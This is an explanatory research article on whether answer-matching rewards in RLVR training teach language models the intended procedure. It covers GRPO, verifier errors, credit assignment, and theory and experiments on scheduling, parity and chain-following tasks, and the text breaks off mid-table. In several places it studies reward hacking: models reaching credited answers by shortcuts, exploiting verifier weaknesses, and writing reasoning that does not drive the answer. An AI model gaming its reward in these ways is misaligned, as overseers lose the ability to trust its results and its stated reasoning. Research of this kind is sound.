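# Do Rewards for Matching a Reference Answer Teach the Intended Procedure?

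## What an answer-matching reward checks and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the answer. The model attempts a problem, the program compares the final answer with a stored correct one, and the training algorithm makes responses with matching answers more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

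An answer-matching reward checks only whether the model's answer matches the reference. The model gets the same reward whether it reached that answer by the algorithm its designers had in mind (the intended procedure), by a rule of thumb that happens to work, or by luck. So it is not obvious what this kind of training teaches.

### How the training works

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. In the older approach, developers trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer, and used its scores as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a simple program. For a school mathematics problem, the program compares the final number in the response with the answer in the dataset. It gives a fixed reward if they match and nothing otherwise.

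An answer-matching reward depends only on whether a response's final answer matches a stored reference. Each training prompt comes with one such reference, called the canonical answer. In a training step, the model writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A rollout usually contains a chain of thought, which is the working the model writes out first, followed by a final answer in an agreed place such as a box. The verifier, which is a program or sometimes another model, extracts the final answer and compares it with the canonical one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

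The rewards then have to become a change in the model's parameters. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO grades each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. The grade, called the advantage, is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

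Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and G is the number of rollouts in the group.

If only the first of four rollouts gives the canonical answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The first rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the text of the first rollout more probable and the text of the other three less probable. Every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the working or the answer. If two of the four rollouts had matched the canonical answer, those two would have had an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. If all four match, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt on that step.

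Real training runs add other components. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which popularised the approach, describes a run with 16 rollouts per question, a limit on how far one update can move the model, and a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy. The run also had a second reward, weighted equally with the first, for putting the reasoning between designated tags. This format reward depends only on the placement of the reasoning, not its quality. Later variants change the formula. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward. With an answer-matching reward, all of these methods still start from whether the final answer matches the reference.

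### One schedule, several ways to find it

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) gives a scheduling problem small enough to solve by hand. Five activities need the same resource, and the task is to find the largest set that can run without overlapping.

| Activity | Start | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:09 | 75 minutes | 07:24 |
| 2 | 07:13 | 70 minutes | 08:23 |
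| 3 | 07:29 | 119 minutes | 09:28 |
| 4 | 08:24 | 114 minutes | 10:18 |
| 5 | 04:48 | 86 minutes | 06:14 |

A textbook algorithm solves every problem of this type. It sorts the activities by finish time, then goes down the list and takes each one that doesn't start before the last chosen one has ended. The sorted order here is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. The algorithm takes activity 5, which ends at 06:14, and skips activity 1, which starts at 06:09. It takes activity 2, which starts at 07:13, and skips activity 3, which starts while 2 is still running. It then takes activity 4, which starts at 08:24, one minute after 2 ends. The schedule contains three activities (5, 2 and 4), so the canonical answer is 3.

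The simplest reward that Alam and Rastogi tried checks only the number of activities the model reports. A model that answers "3" to every scheduling problem gets full marks on this one. So does a model that picks activities 1, 2 and 4 and reports that it chose three, even though 1 and 2 overlap by eleven minutes.

Training sets contain many problems, and always answering "3" fails on any instance whose answer is 4. Other wrong procedures are harder to eliminate. Sorting by start time instead of finish time gives the same order here (5, 1, 2, 3, 4) and the same picks (5, 2 and 4). Taking the shortest activity first also gives the same set: it picks activity 2, at 70 minutes, skips 1, which clashes with it, adds 5 and 4, and skips 3, which also clashes. Even a verifier that compared the chosen activities as well as the count would reward both rules.

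But neither rule is correct in general. If a sixth activity runs from 04:00 to 11:00, the start-time rule selects it first, which blocks all the others and gives an answer of 1 when the correct answer is still 3. The shortest-first rule fails when a twenty-minute activity overlaps the end of one long activity and the start of the next, because it selects the short one and loses both long ones.

Two procedures that give the same outputs on every training input earn the same reward, even if they differ on other inputs. Because a training set is finite, any number of procedures can give the same outputs on it. More varied examples rule out more of the wrong ones, but those that remain all earn the same reward.

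An answer-matching reward can also favour the wrong procedure. A model sorting a long table in running text can easily make mistakes. Suppose a model attempts the right algorithm but makes a mistake on one problem in five, and so earns 0.8 on average. Suppose also that the start-time rule, carried out without mistakes, gives the right number on nine training problems in ten. (Both figures are invented.) The rule then earns 0.9 on average, so training favours it over the right algorithm.

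### Wrong routes, accepted errors and rejected correct answers

People who call a verifiable reward unreliable may be referring to any of three different problems. We can illustrate all three with the scheduling problem and two badly written verifiers.

| Response | Answer right? | Intended procedure? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "3" with no working | yes | no | 1 |
| Writes "4"; the verifier tolerates an error of one | no | no | 1 |
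| Sorts, selects 5, 2, 4 and writes "three"; the verifier expects a digit | yes | yes | 0 |

The response in the top row takes a shortcut, earning the reward without carrying out the intended procedure. The verifier is correct here, since the answer matches. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural example. A problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. The expected solution uses number theory. One model instead took the sixth root, which put the primes near 200,162, and tried nearby primes until a product matched.

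Ren and colleagues object to a search or a guess that replaces the step the problem was meant to test, not to every method that differs from the reference solution. The same technique can be acceptable on other problems, for instance where trying candidates is an accepted method and the search covers all of them. On hard science and mathematics problems, they judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited to each of eleven models came from invalid shortcuts. These figures are rough because the panel of AI judges behind them agreed with human experts on only about three quarters of solutions. They also come from testing finished models rather than from a training run, although training uses the same kind of answer check.

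*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines a shortcut more narrowly, as reasoning whose answer passes while a hint or loophole is present but fails once the researchers remove it. This definition is easy to test, but it would miss the start-time rule, which relies on no removable hint.

The middle row is an accepted error, or false positive, in which the verifier rewards a response that fails the task. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited mathematics verifiers and found one that compares numbers with a relative tolerance, so the error it allows grows with the size of the answer. It rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards.

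In the bottom row, the response is entirely correct but receives no reward. This is a false negative, the usual kind of mistake with rule-based mathematics verifiers. A program that compares strings, for example, will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In *TinyV* (2025), language models rechecked 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. That percentage is a share of the rejected responses only. The share of correct responses that the verifier rejects is a different figure, because it also counts the many correct responses the verifier accepted.

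A corrected verifier accepts fewer wrong answers and rejects fewer correct ones, but it still rewards correct answers reached by a bad method. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) track the reward the model trains on alongside what they call the oracle reward, the score a fully correct verifier would give. In their arithmetic tasks, a gap between the two rewards reveals a faulty verifier, but a model that reached the right sum by a bad method would score 1 on both.

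One could instead define the task to include the method. Gupta and Joshi point out that taking the correct final answer as the standard "is already a choice", and that under a stricter standard, a right answer with flawed steps is also a false positive. Much of the disagreement about how often verifiers fail comes from people choosing different standards.

### When a shortcut amounts to reward hacking

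"Reward hacking" often serves as a loose name for any case in which a system collects its reward without doing the job. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. It involves two reward functions: the true reward, which measures what the designers want, and the proxy, which the training uses. Write J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) for the average reward that a model with behaviour π would collect under each. The pair is hackable if there are two behaviours π and π′ such that

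J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though it cleans half as many rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot may still ignore the kitchen, but it can't raise its proxy reward by cleaning fewer rooms.

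Whether the start-time rule counts as a hack depends on the true reward and on where the model started. In the earlier example, the right algorithm with slips scores 0.8 and the rule scores 0.9. If the designers only want right numbers on problems like those in training, the proxy is the true reward, and switching from the algorithm to the rule is an improvement. If they give credit only to responses that run the algorithm and also get the number right, the switch is a hack, because it raises the proxy from 0.8 to 0.9 while the true reward drops from 0.8 to zero.

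Now suppose the model began by guessing, with 20% of its answers right and no algorithm. Learning the rule raises the proxy from 0.2 to 0.9, while the true reward stays at zero. Under the definition, this change is not a hack because the true reward did not fall, even though the model has learned a shortcut and none of the intended procedure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking as pursuing the proxy in a way that pushes the true reward below what some base policy achieves. This definition also excludes the change if the base policy is the model before training, because its true reward was already zero and could not fall.

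The case is clearer when the verifier accepts wrong answers. If a model moves from right answers to these wrong ones, the true reward falls under almost any view of the task, so Egashira and colleagues treat such failures as a special case of reward hacking.

Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy is nearly impossible. If every behaviour that involves some randomness is allowed, two reward functions form a hackable pair unless one of them is constant or they rank all behaviours identically. Almost every answer-matching reward is therefore hackable in theory, but the theorem does not help predict what a particular training run will produce.

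### Whether the procedure matters if the answers are right

The start-time rule is more likely to fail on longer inputs, because each extra activity in a schedule is another chance for one that starts early and runs long, and the rule fails on those. A model that learned this rule could therefore score perfectly on short problems and fail on longer ones. Alam and Rastogi used different problem lengths for training and testing, so their scheduling experiments are directly relevant.

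Inputs can also change without getting larger. Shuffling the activity numbers doesn't stop the textbook algorithm from finding the same schedule, but it makes a memorised list of answers useless. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained with RLVR on rule-finding puzzles exploited weaknesses in the verifier instead of working out the rule. A model that does this has no rule to apply to a new case.

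The last reason is that some people read the chain of thought to decide whether to believe an answer or to find out where it went wrong, which requires that the reasoning actually produced the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with RLVR on 40 tasks. They cut the chain of thought short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. If it hardly changes, the model had in effect settled on the answer before writing the reasoning. After training, the reasoning mattered less to the answer than before on 19 tasks, and it mattered very little on 18. Where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and was also too vague to check, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

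A model whose answers don't depend on its written reasoning may still run a sound algorithm internally, so the experiment shows that the written reasoning is a poor guide to the procedure but doesn't show whether the procedure is bad. The effect also didn't hold for every task. On tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the written reasoning reliably became more important to the answer.

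*DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known expression of the opposing view, that only outputs matter. Its reward depended on the final answer "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", because the developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches without any reward for doing so.

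Rewarding the steps also has a practical problem, because it usually requires a second model to grade them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the model in training can learn to write steps that only look correct to the grader. By its account, a task with a checkable answer doesn't need such process rewards.

This view is partly right, because a procedure that gives the right answer on every possible input is a correct algorithm for the task, however odd it looks. But the reward covers only the training inputs, and a high score on a competition covers only a few more of the same kind. If the model will only ever face problems like those, and nobody needs to rely on its working, then correct outputs are enough. Otherwise, someone has to find out which procedure the model learned. That is difficult for competition mathematics, where a problem may have many good solutions.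 It is much easier for scheduling, because the right algorithm is known and one can write down inputs, like the sixth activity above, on which the start-time rule gives a different answer.

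## How a reward on the final answer shapes the steps before it

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a model sorts the activities by finish time but makes a mistake later and reports the wrong number, the update makes both the sorting and the mistake less likely. If it sorts by start time and the number happens to match, the update makes sorting by start time more likely. Deciding which steps deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment, and an answer-matching reward doesn't distinguish between steps within a single rollout.

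Any credit assignment to individual steps has to come from averaging over many rollouts. Suppose a model sorts by finish time in 50 of 100 rollouts, and 30 of those 50 end with the canonical answer, compared with 15 of the other 50. Sorting then appears in half of all rollouts but in two thirds of the rewarded ones (30 of 45). An algorithm that makes rewarded rollouts more likely will therefore raise the share that sort, even though it also credits some bad steps and penalises some good ones.

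### The task-advantage ratio

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, turned this into an exact condition. They treat a language model as a fixed set of skills. Each skill takes the text so far and produces one next token, and at each step the model picks a skill at random according to its current probabilities. Training changes those probabilities and leaves the skills themselves alone. The task-advantage ratio compares the chance of reward when the model takes a given step with the chance when it doesn't:

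ρ = P(reward | step taken) / P(reward | step not taken)

For sorting in the example above, the ratio is 30/50 divided by 15/50, or 2.

Barzilai and colleagues train only on rewarded rollouts. The expected change in a step's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is then proportional to a simple difference:

P(step | reward) − P(step)

This is the step's share of the rewarded rollouts minus its share of all rollouts, or 2/3 − 1/2 for sorting. By Bayes' rule, P(step | reward) equals P(step) × P(reward | step) / P(reward). So the difference is positive exactly when rollouts with the step earn the reward more often than the average rollout. The average is a mixture of rollouts with the step and rollouts without it, so beating the average is the same as beating the rollouts without it, which means ρ > 1. Their theorem writes the result as

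expected change in logit = ηγ² × P(step | reward) × (1 − P(step)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

where η is the learning rate and γ is a constant that sets how strongly each skill favours its token. Everything before the last bracket is positive as long as the model sometimes takes the step and sometimes doesn't. The last bracket therefore sets the direction. Training reinforces the step if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1.

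The formula does not depend on whether the step is correct. In the scheduling example, one model earns 0.8 when it attempts the textbook algorithm and 0.9 when it uses the start-time rule. If those are its only two options, the ratio for the textbook algorithm is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so training makes the model less likely to attempt that algorithm.

The ratio also depends on the model's other steps. A good first step does little to raise the expected reward if the model usually goes wrong later.

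### How a weak start can lock in the wrong steps

The smallest example in Barzilai and colleagues' paper has two steps. The prompt is a single symbol, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model adds two more symbols, each 1 or 2. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, accepts "2, 2" only after prompt 1, and rejects every mixed pair. The right operation at both steps is to write 1, which always earns the reward. Writing 2 twice earns it half the time.

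Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step, whatever the prompt. If it writes 1 first, it needs another 1, which has probability p. If it writes 2 first, it needs another 2 and the prompt has to be 1, which together have probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 at the first step is therefore

ρ = p / ((1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 − p)

By symmetry the second step has the same ratio. It exceeds 1 when p is above 1/3.

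| Starting p | Ratio for writing 1 | Reward at the start | Share of 1s in rewarded rollouts | Reward after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.67 | 1 |

At p = 0.2, only 11% of the rewarded rollouts contain the right operation, so training on them pushes p down, which lowers that share further until the model always writes 2. At p = 0.5, training instead pushes p up until the model always writes 1.

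The two models start with almost the same reward, and the reward goes up in both runs. On the training curve alone, the weaker model would appear to improve from 0.36 to 0.5 and then stop. The average reward at probability p is p² + (1 − p)²/2, which is lowest at p = 1/3, so training lowers p if it starts below 1/3 and raises p if it starts above. Barzilai and colleagues proved the result for infinitely large batches, so more samples per update would not help the weaker model. The arithmetic is the same whether "2, 2" after prompt 1 is a legitimate answer or an accepted error.

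The trap works because prompt 2, which would expose the wrong steps, contributes little to training. At p = 0.2, the model earns the reward on 68% of its rollouts for prompt 1 and 4% for prompt 2. Prompt 1 therefore supplies 17 of every 18 rewarded rollouts, and nearly all of those 17 contain "2, 2".

The exact threshold depends on how the training algorithm weights prompts. The 1/3 comes from pooling the rewarded rollouts of all prompts, as Barzilai and colleagues do in their proof. They describe a slightly different training procedure, in which the model retries each prompt until it succeeds. Under that procedure, prompt 2 would supply half of the training data, all of it "1, 1", and the trap would disappear. GRPO falls between the two. It divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts on which success is rare, and with very large groups its formula gives a threshold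 of 1/4 for this example. With groups of four, though, about 85% of the groups for prompt 2 would contain no success when p = 0.2, and the model learns nothing from those.

The same reward on the same problem can teach the right steps to one base model and the wrong steps to another, though we shouldn't expect the specific value of 1/3 to carry over to real training runs.

### Parity, and problems where each right step helps

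Even when the ratio is above 1, it may be so close to 1 that learning is too slow to be practical. The standard example is parity, where the input is a string of d values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. In Barzilai and colleagues' version, the model goes through the string one value at a time and either multiplies the value into a running product or skips it.

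Suppose the string is −1, 1, −1, 1 and the hidden subset is the first two positions, so the answer is −1. A model that multiplies the first and fourth positions also gets −1. Over all strings, every wrong subset gives the right answer exactly half the time, whether it is wrong in one place or in ten.

A right choice at one position therefore raises the reward rate only if the model also chooses rightly at all the others. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the chance of that is 1/2^(d−1). The reward rate is ½(1 + 1/2^(d−1)) with the right choice and ½ without it, so the ratio exceeds 1 by 1/2^(d−1). With ten values, the reward rates are 50.1% and 50%. With fifty values, the advantage is about two parts in a quadrillion. The average update still favors the right choice, unlike in the two-step trap, but nobody could run enough rollouts to detect the advantage.

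Now suppose each wrong choice multiplies the chance of reward by some factor λ, which can be thought of as the chance of recovering from that mistake. The right choice is then 1/λ times as likely to lead to reward as the wrong one, however long the problem is. If λ is 0.5 at every step, this ratio is 2 at every step.

Barzilai and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of problem. If the right choice at every one of S steps has a ratio of at least 1 + α, every wrong choice has a ratio below 1, and this stays true as the model improves, then training finds the right sequence. The number of updates in the guarantee grows as

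(1 + 1/α) × S²

apart from a logarithmic factor. It also grows steeply if the base model rarely picks one of the right steps. With λ fixed at 0.5, going from 10 steps to 20 roughly quadruples the bound. For parity, going from 10 values to 20 multiplies it by about four thousand, because α shrinks as well.

A capable model that nearly always reaches the right answer despite a bad step gets very little pressure to stop taking that step. In terms of λ, the factor 1 + 1/α equals 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 when the model recovers from half its mistakes and 100 when it recovers from 99% of them.

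Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning problems are more like this than like parity, since a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer without eliminating it. They did not measure this effect, but it seems plausible for a long algebra problem with a numerical answer. It is less plausible for yes-or-no questions, where a garbled derivation still has an even chance of being marked right.

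Rewarding the steps removes the difficulty with parity. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the type of neural network used in language models. The transformer learns the whole chain of a parity calculation in a single update if each intermediate product is rewarded, but when only the final answer is rewarded, the update contains little information about which values matter.

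But a final-answer reward can also be enough for parity if the base model has already seen the procedure. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on strings of 50 values, where the answer was the product of all 50. In one set-up, a quarter of the training examples showed the running product after each value, and the rest gave only the answer. After millions of examples, the model's most likely response was still a guess without any working, and it was right half the time. They then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for the final token. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% almost immediately, and the typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

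The task-advantage ratio explains the speed. The base model had learned to do the worked version perfectly and wrote it about a quarter of the time. A worked response is always right and a guess is right half the time, so the ratio for starting on the working is 2. In an idealised version of the training, Tsilivis and colleagues show that the odds of a worked response double in each round. Even if only one response in a hundred began with working, seven rounds would make such responses the majority. The credit goes to one decision, to write the working out, and not to fifty separate decisions that pay off only together. (Their proof uses a reward that checks the whole chain, but most of their experiments with a final-answer reward gave the same result.)

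Reinforcement learning can amplify a procedure only if the base model has already learned it. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to multiply two seven-digit numbers, with worked solutions in 10% of the examples, the base model failed to learn the worked solutions in all three runs, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify.

### Finding the end of a chain

In Barzilai and colleagues' model, each step has its own probabilities, so what the model learns at step 3 doesn't help it at step 4. But many real procedures repeat one operation. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task like this, where the model has to follow a chain of arrows to its end.

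The prompt describes two separate chains of equal length, for example 4 → 7 → 2 → 5 and 1 → 8 → 3 → 6. It lists the arrows in arbitrary order and ends with a starting point, say 7. The model writes one number after another until it writes the end of either chain, here 5 or 6. The reward is 1 if that number is the end of the chain containing the starting point, here 5, and 0 otherwise.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this task without intermediate steps. But the reward doesn't determine which steps the model takes, and they construct two very different solutions to the task.

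One solution follows the arrows, starting from 7 and writing 2 and then 5. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can do this and earn a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

The other solution mostly steps backwards. From 7 it might write 4, 7, 4, 7, 2, 7, 2 and finally 5. It almost never crosses to the other chain, so the end it eventually reaches is almost always the right one. The reward can again be made as close to 1 as desired, but the response can be arbitrarily long.

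### Why training picks the direct route, given short problems

Although direct traversal and the aimless walk can both earn nearly full reward, training finds the direct route under the right conditions. The reason lies in what happens before the model is any good. Early in training, the model sometimes jumps to an unrelated place in either chain. Once it has done that, it has lost track of where it started, and by the symmetry of the two chains it is equally likely to finish on either. Ran-Milo and colleagues write the average reward as

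(1 − h) × S + h/2

where h is the chance of at least one such jump, and S is the chance of reaching the right end if there is none.

Suppose the model jumps with probability 10% at each step and otherwise moves forward. Starting two steps from the end, it avoids jumping 81% of the time, and its average reward is 0.905. Halving its jump rate to 5% would raise its average reward to about 0.951, which is a clear training signal to jump less.

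When the same model starts a hundred steps from the end, it almost always jumps at least once. Its average reward is 0.500, which would rise only to 0.503 if the jump rate were halved. This difference shrinks exponentially as chains get longer. As with parity, the model gets half the reward on average, almost regardless of what it does at any one step.

Walking backwards also lowers the expected reward at this stage, because every extra step is another chance to switch chains, so training favours the direct route over an aimless one. This argument holds only if the base model has a real chance of switching chains at the start. A model that already wandered up and down the right chain without ever leaving it would earn full reward, so training would not change it. The proof also assumes that the base model is slightly more likely to step forwards than backwards.

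Given those conditions, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two results about the mix of training problems:

- If a fixed share of the problems start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to step forwards with any desired reliability, in a time that grows with the square of the chain length. This holds for every starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training.
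- If every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost exactly where it began for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

Training on short problems can teach a model to solve long ones because the model uses the same rule at every point in the chain. A model that has learned to follow an arrow two steps from the end will also follow one a hundred steps from the end.

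The theorem for the favourable case allows a mixture of very easy and very hard problems with nothing in between. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such gaps can still slow training. In its task, the model starts from some state, applies a list of operations in the right order and earns a reward if the final state is correct. The model can already carry out a single operation perfectly and only has to learn which one comes next. Training succeeds on short lists, but beyond a critical length the initial training signal shrinks exponentially as the list grows.

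Training on a mixture of lengths can overcome this barrier. If each length is only a constant multiple of the one before, say double, progress on one length soon makes the next one learnable. If the lengths are much farther apart, the model masters one, gets almost no reward on the next for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when training models on multiplication problems of different sizes. A smooth range of sizes led to steady progress, but with widely spaced sizes, models improved on the harder problems only after long delays or not at all.

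Huang and colleagues' theory also assumes that applying the operations in the wrong order, or repeating some of them, almost never leads to the right final state. They note that this makes the reward good evidence that the model followed the intended steps. The theory therefore explains how a final-answer reward can teach a long procedure when almost nothing else works, but not how it could favor that procedure over a shortcut that also earns the reward.

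### Experiments with small transformers and with Qwen

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested one-layer transformers on the chain task without several of the simplifications in their proofs. The results below are for starting points spread evenly along the chain.

| Numbers in each chain | Right answers | Right answers by direct traversal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

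Because the task is simple, a program can check the route as well as the answer. On about 5% of the test problems with the longest chains, the model reached the right answer by a route other than direct traversal. Direct traversal still dominates, but a correct answer is slightly less reliable evidence of it with twelve numbers than with four.

In another run, the model trained only on problems that started at most four steps from the end of a twelve-number chain. It then solved every test problem by direct traversal, including those that started eleven steps from the end.

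The more realistic experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with three billion parameters. Each problem gives a shuffled list of equations such as x_15 = (x_11 + 1) mod 2, the value of one or more variables, and a variable to find. "Mod 2" means every value is 0 or 1. To get the answer, the model has to work out which variables depend on which and compute them in order. A problem's difficulty is its depth, the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to the answer. The reward depended on the final answer and the format of the response.

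Ran-Milo and colleagues trained the model on different mixtures and tested it on 1,000 problems of depth 14. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size.

| Depths in training | Qwen, accuracy at depth 14 | Llama, accuracy at depth 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Since every answer is 0 or 1, a model that guesses scores about 50%. Training on the same kind of problem as in the test left both models close to that score. Training on easier problems, none as deep as those in the test, worked far better.

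The mixtures helped because they included easy problems, not because they were more varied. Ran-Milo and colleagues compared two training sets, each with three levels of difficulty and the same share of the hardest level. Qwen scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. Easy problems weren't enough on their own, since training on only very simple problems didn't carry over to the hard ones.

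A further experiment used a much smaller model that had already seen worked solutions to problems with up to ten arithmetic operations, and tested it on problems with twenty. The model scored 43.15% after training only on twenty-operation problems, 78.68% after training on problems with ten to seventeen operations, and 84.77% after training on a mixture of ten to twenty. The scoring was more lenient than in the Qwen experiments, because a problem counted as solved if any of 128 sampled answers was right. So even the model trained only on twenty-operation problems could solve many of them some of the time.

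To test whether Qwen had learned the intended procedure, Ran-Milo and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.1, classify 100 correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies. It judged that 98 of them traced the chain back from the target variable to a known value and then computed forwards. This is decent evidence that Qwen's written solutions follow the procedure, but it covers only correct solutions. A model's written reasoning also does not always produce its answer, as Yu and colleagues found on other tasks with a Qwen model of the same size.

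### What the theories assume

All the positive results above start from a base model that already has the necessary pieces. Barzilai and colleagues give it a fixed set of skills, Huang and colleagues give it perfect single operations, and Ran-Milo and colleagues give it a slight preference for moving forwards. These results explain how a final-answer reward selects and strengthens steps the model already sometimes takes, but not how it could produce a step the model never takes.

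Barzilai and colleagues' model also chooses each skill without regard to the text so far. In the two-step example, it therefore can't write "2, 2" after prompt 1 and "1, 1" after prompt 2, which would earn full reward. A real language model could learn that shortcut. It could also get out of the trap by noticing a mistake and going back, which a model with a fixed number of steps can't do.

Their count of updates covers only rewarded rollouts and omits the many failed attempts needed to find them. If a problem has 20 steps, the model chooses correctly half the time, and each mistake halves the chance of reward, only about one rollout in 300 would earn the reward at the start. The number of updates may grow with the square of the length, but the number of rollouts needed for the early updates grows exponentially. Their analysis also omits the penalty *DeepSeek-R1* used for drifting from a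 reference model, which would limit both good and bad changes.

Ran-Milo and colleagues' proofs cover a one-layer network with a simplified attention mechanism (the part that determines which earlier tokens to use) and exact average updates instead of sampled ones. Their experiments suggest that the role of easy problems doesn't depend on these details. But in the tasks they tested, one repeated operation solves every problem and no simple rule of thumb does well. Easy problems could do harm where a shortcut works on short inputs but fails on long ones, as the start-time rule often does, because they would raise the ratio for the shortcut too.

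Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure the task-advantage ratio in a real language model. In principle, one could sample many rollouts, group them by whether they contain a given step, and compare how often each group earns the reward. The rollouts should all come from the same prompt, since a model may use a step mostly on easy problems, which would make the step look more useful than it is. Recognising the step in free-form text is harder. For most mathematics problems, this requires judging what the model was doing, but for scheduling, a program can check whether the model listed the activities in order of finish time.

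## Two scheduling and sequence problems where the algorithm is known

Alam and Rastogi ran this kind of check on activity scheduling and the longest increasing subsequence, using models they had trained with answer-matching rewards. They looked at the schedules, the subsequences and the sorting as well as the final numbers. On scheduling, rewarding only the right number also made the model's schedules much better. On subsequences, the same reward made the model stop writing out its reasoning, even as its answers became more consistent.

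### The tasks and the data

A subsequence keeps some of the numbers in a list, in their original order, and drops the rest. The task is to find the longest one whose values keep rising. Alam and Rastogi's example has five rows with the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606. The answer is rows 3, 4 and 5 (335, 452, 606), with a length of 3.

Two textbook algorithms solve this. Dynamic programming finds the length of the longest rising subsequence ending at each row by adding one to the longest length among earlier rows with smaller values. In the example, the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is 3.

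Patience sorting goes through the list once and keeps a row of numbers called tails. Each new value replaces the first tail that is at least as large, or is added to the end of the row if there is no such tail. In the example, the tails are (797), then (476), (335), (335, 452) and finally (335, 452, 606). The final number of tails is the length of the longest increasing subsequence.

Alam and Rastogi generated random problems with 5 to 16 rows and kept only those with exactly one optimal solution. For the scheduling problems, they also checked that the earliest-finish algorithm returns that solution. Each problem therefore has only one correct list of row numbers and one correct count.

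Because the optimum is unique, any other set of the same size must include an overlap. If the best schedule has three activities and a model reports that count but lists a different three, its schedule is invalid. But a correct list doesn't show which algorithm the model used. A model could also start from the end of the day and repeatedly choose the activity with the latest start that fits. This method always finds a largest schedule too, so when there is only one, it produces the same list.

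Each task had 2,000 problems, split by length into training and test sets. The test sets had 462 problems for scheduling and 428 for subsequences. Half of the problems included a hint naming the algorithm, such as sorting by end time and then picking greedily. The hints did not significantly change test accuracy, so not knowing which algorithm to use probably wasn't the main obstacle.

### Five rewards

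Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 updates, each on 256 problems with eight rollouts per problem. Every response had to end with a list of row numbers, s, and a count, a. S and A are the canonical list and count, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Formula | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1(a = A) | both |
| Answer plus format | 0.9 × 1(a = A) + 0.1 × 1(format is valid) | subsequences |
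| Exact sequence | 1(s = S) | both |
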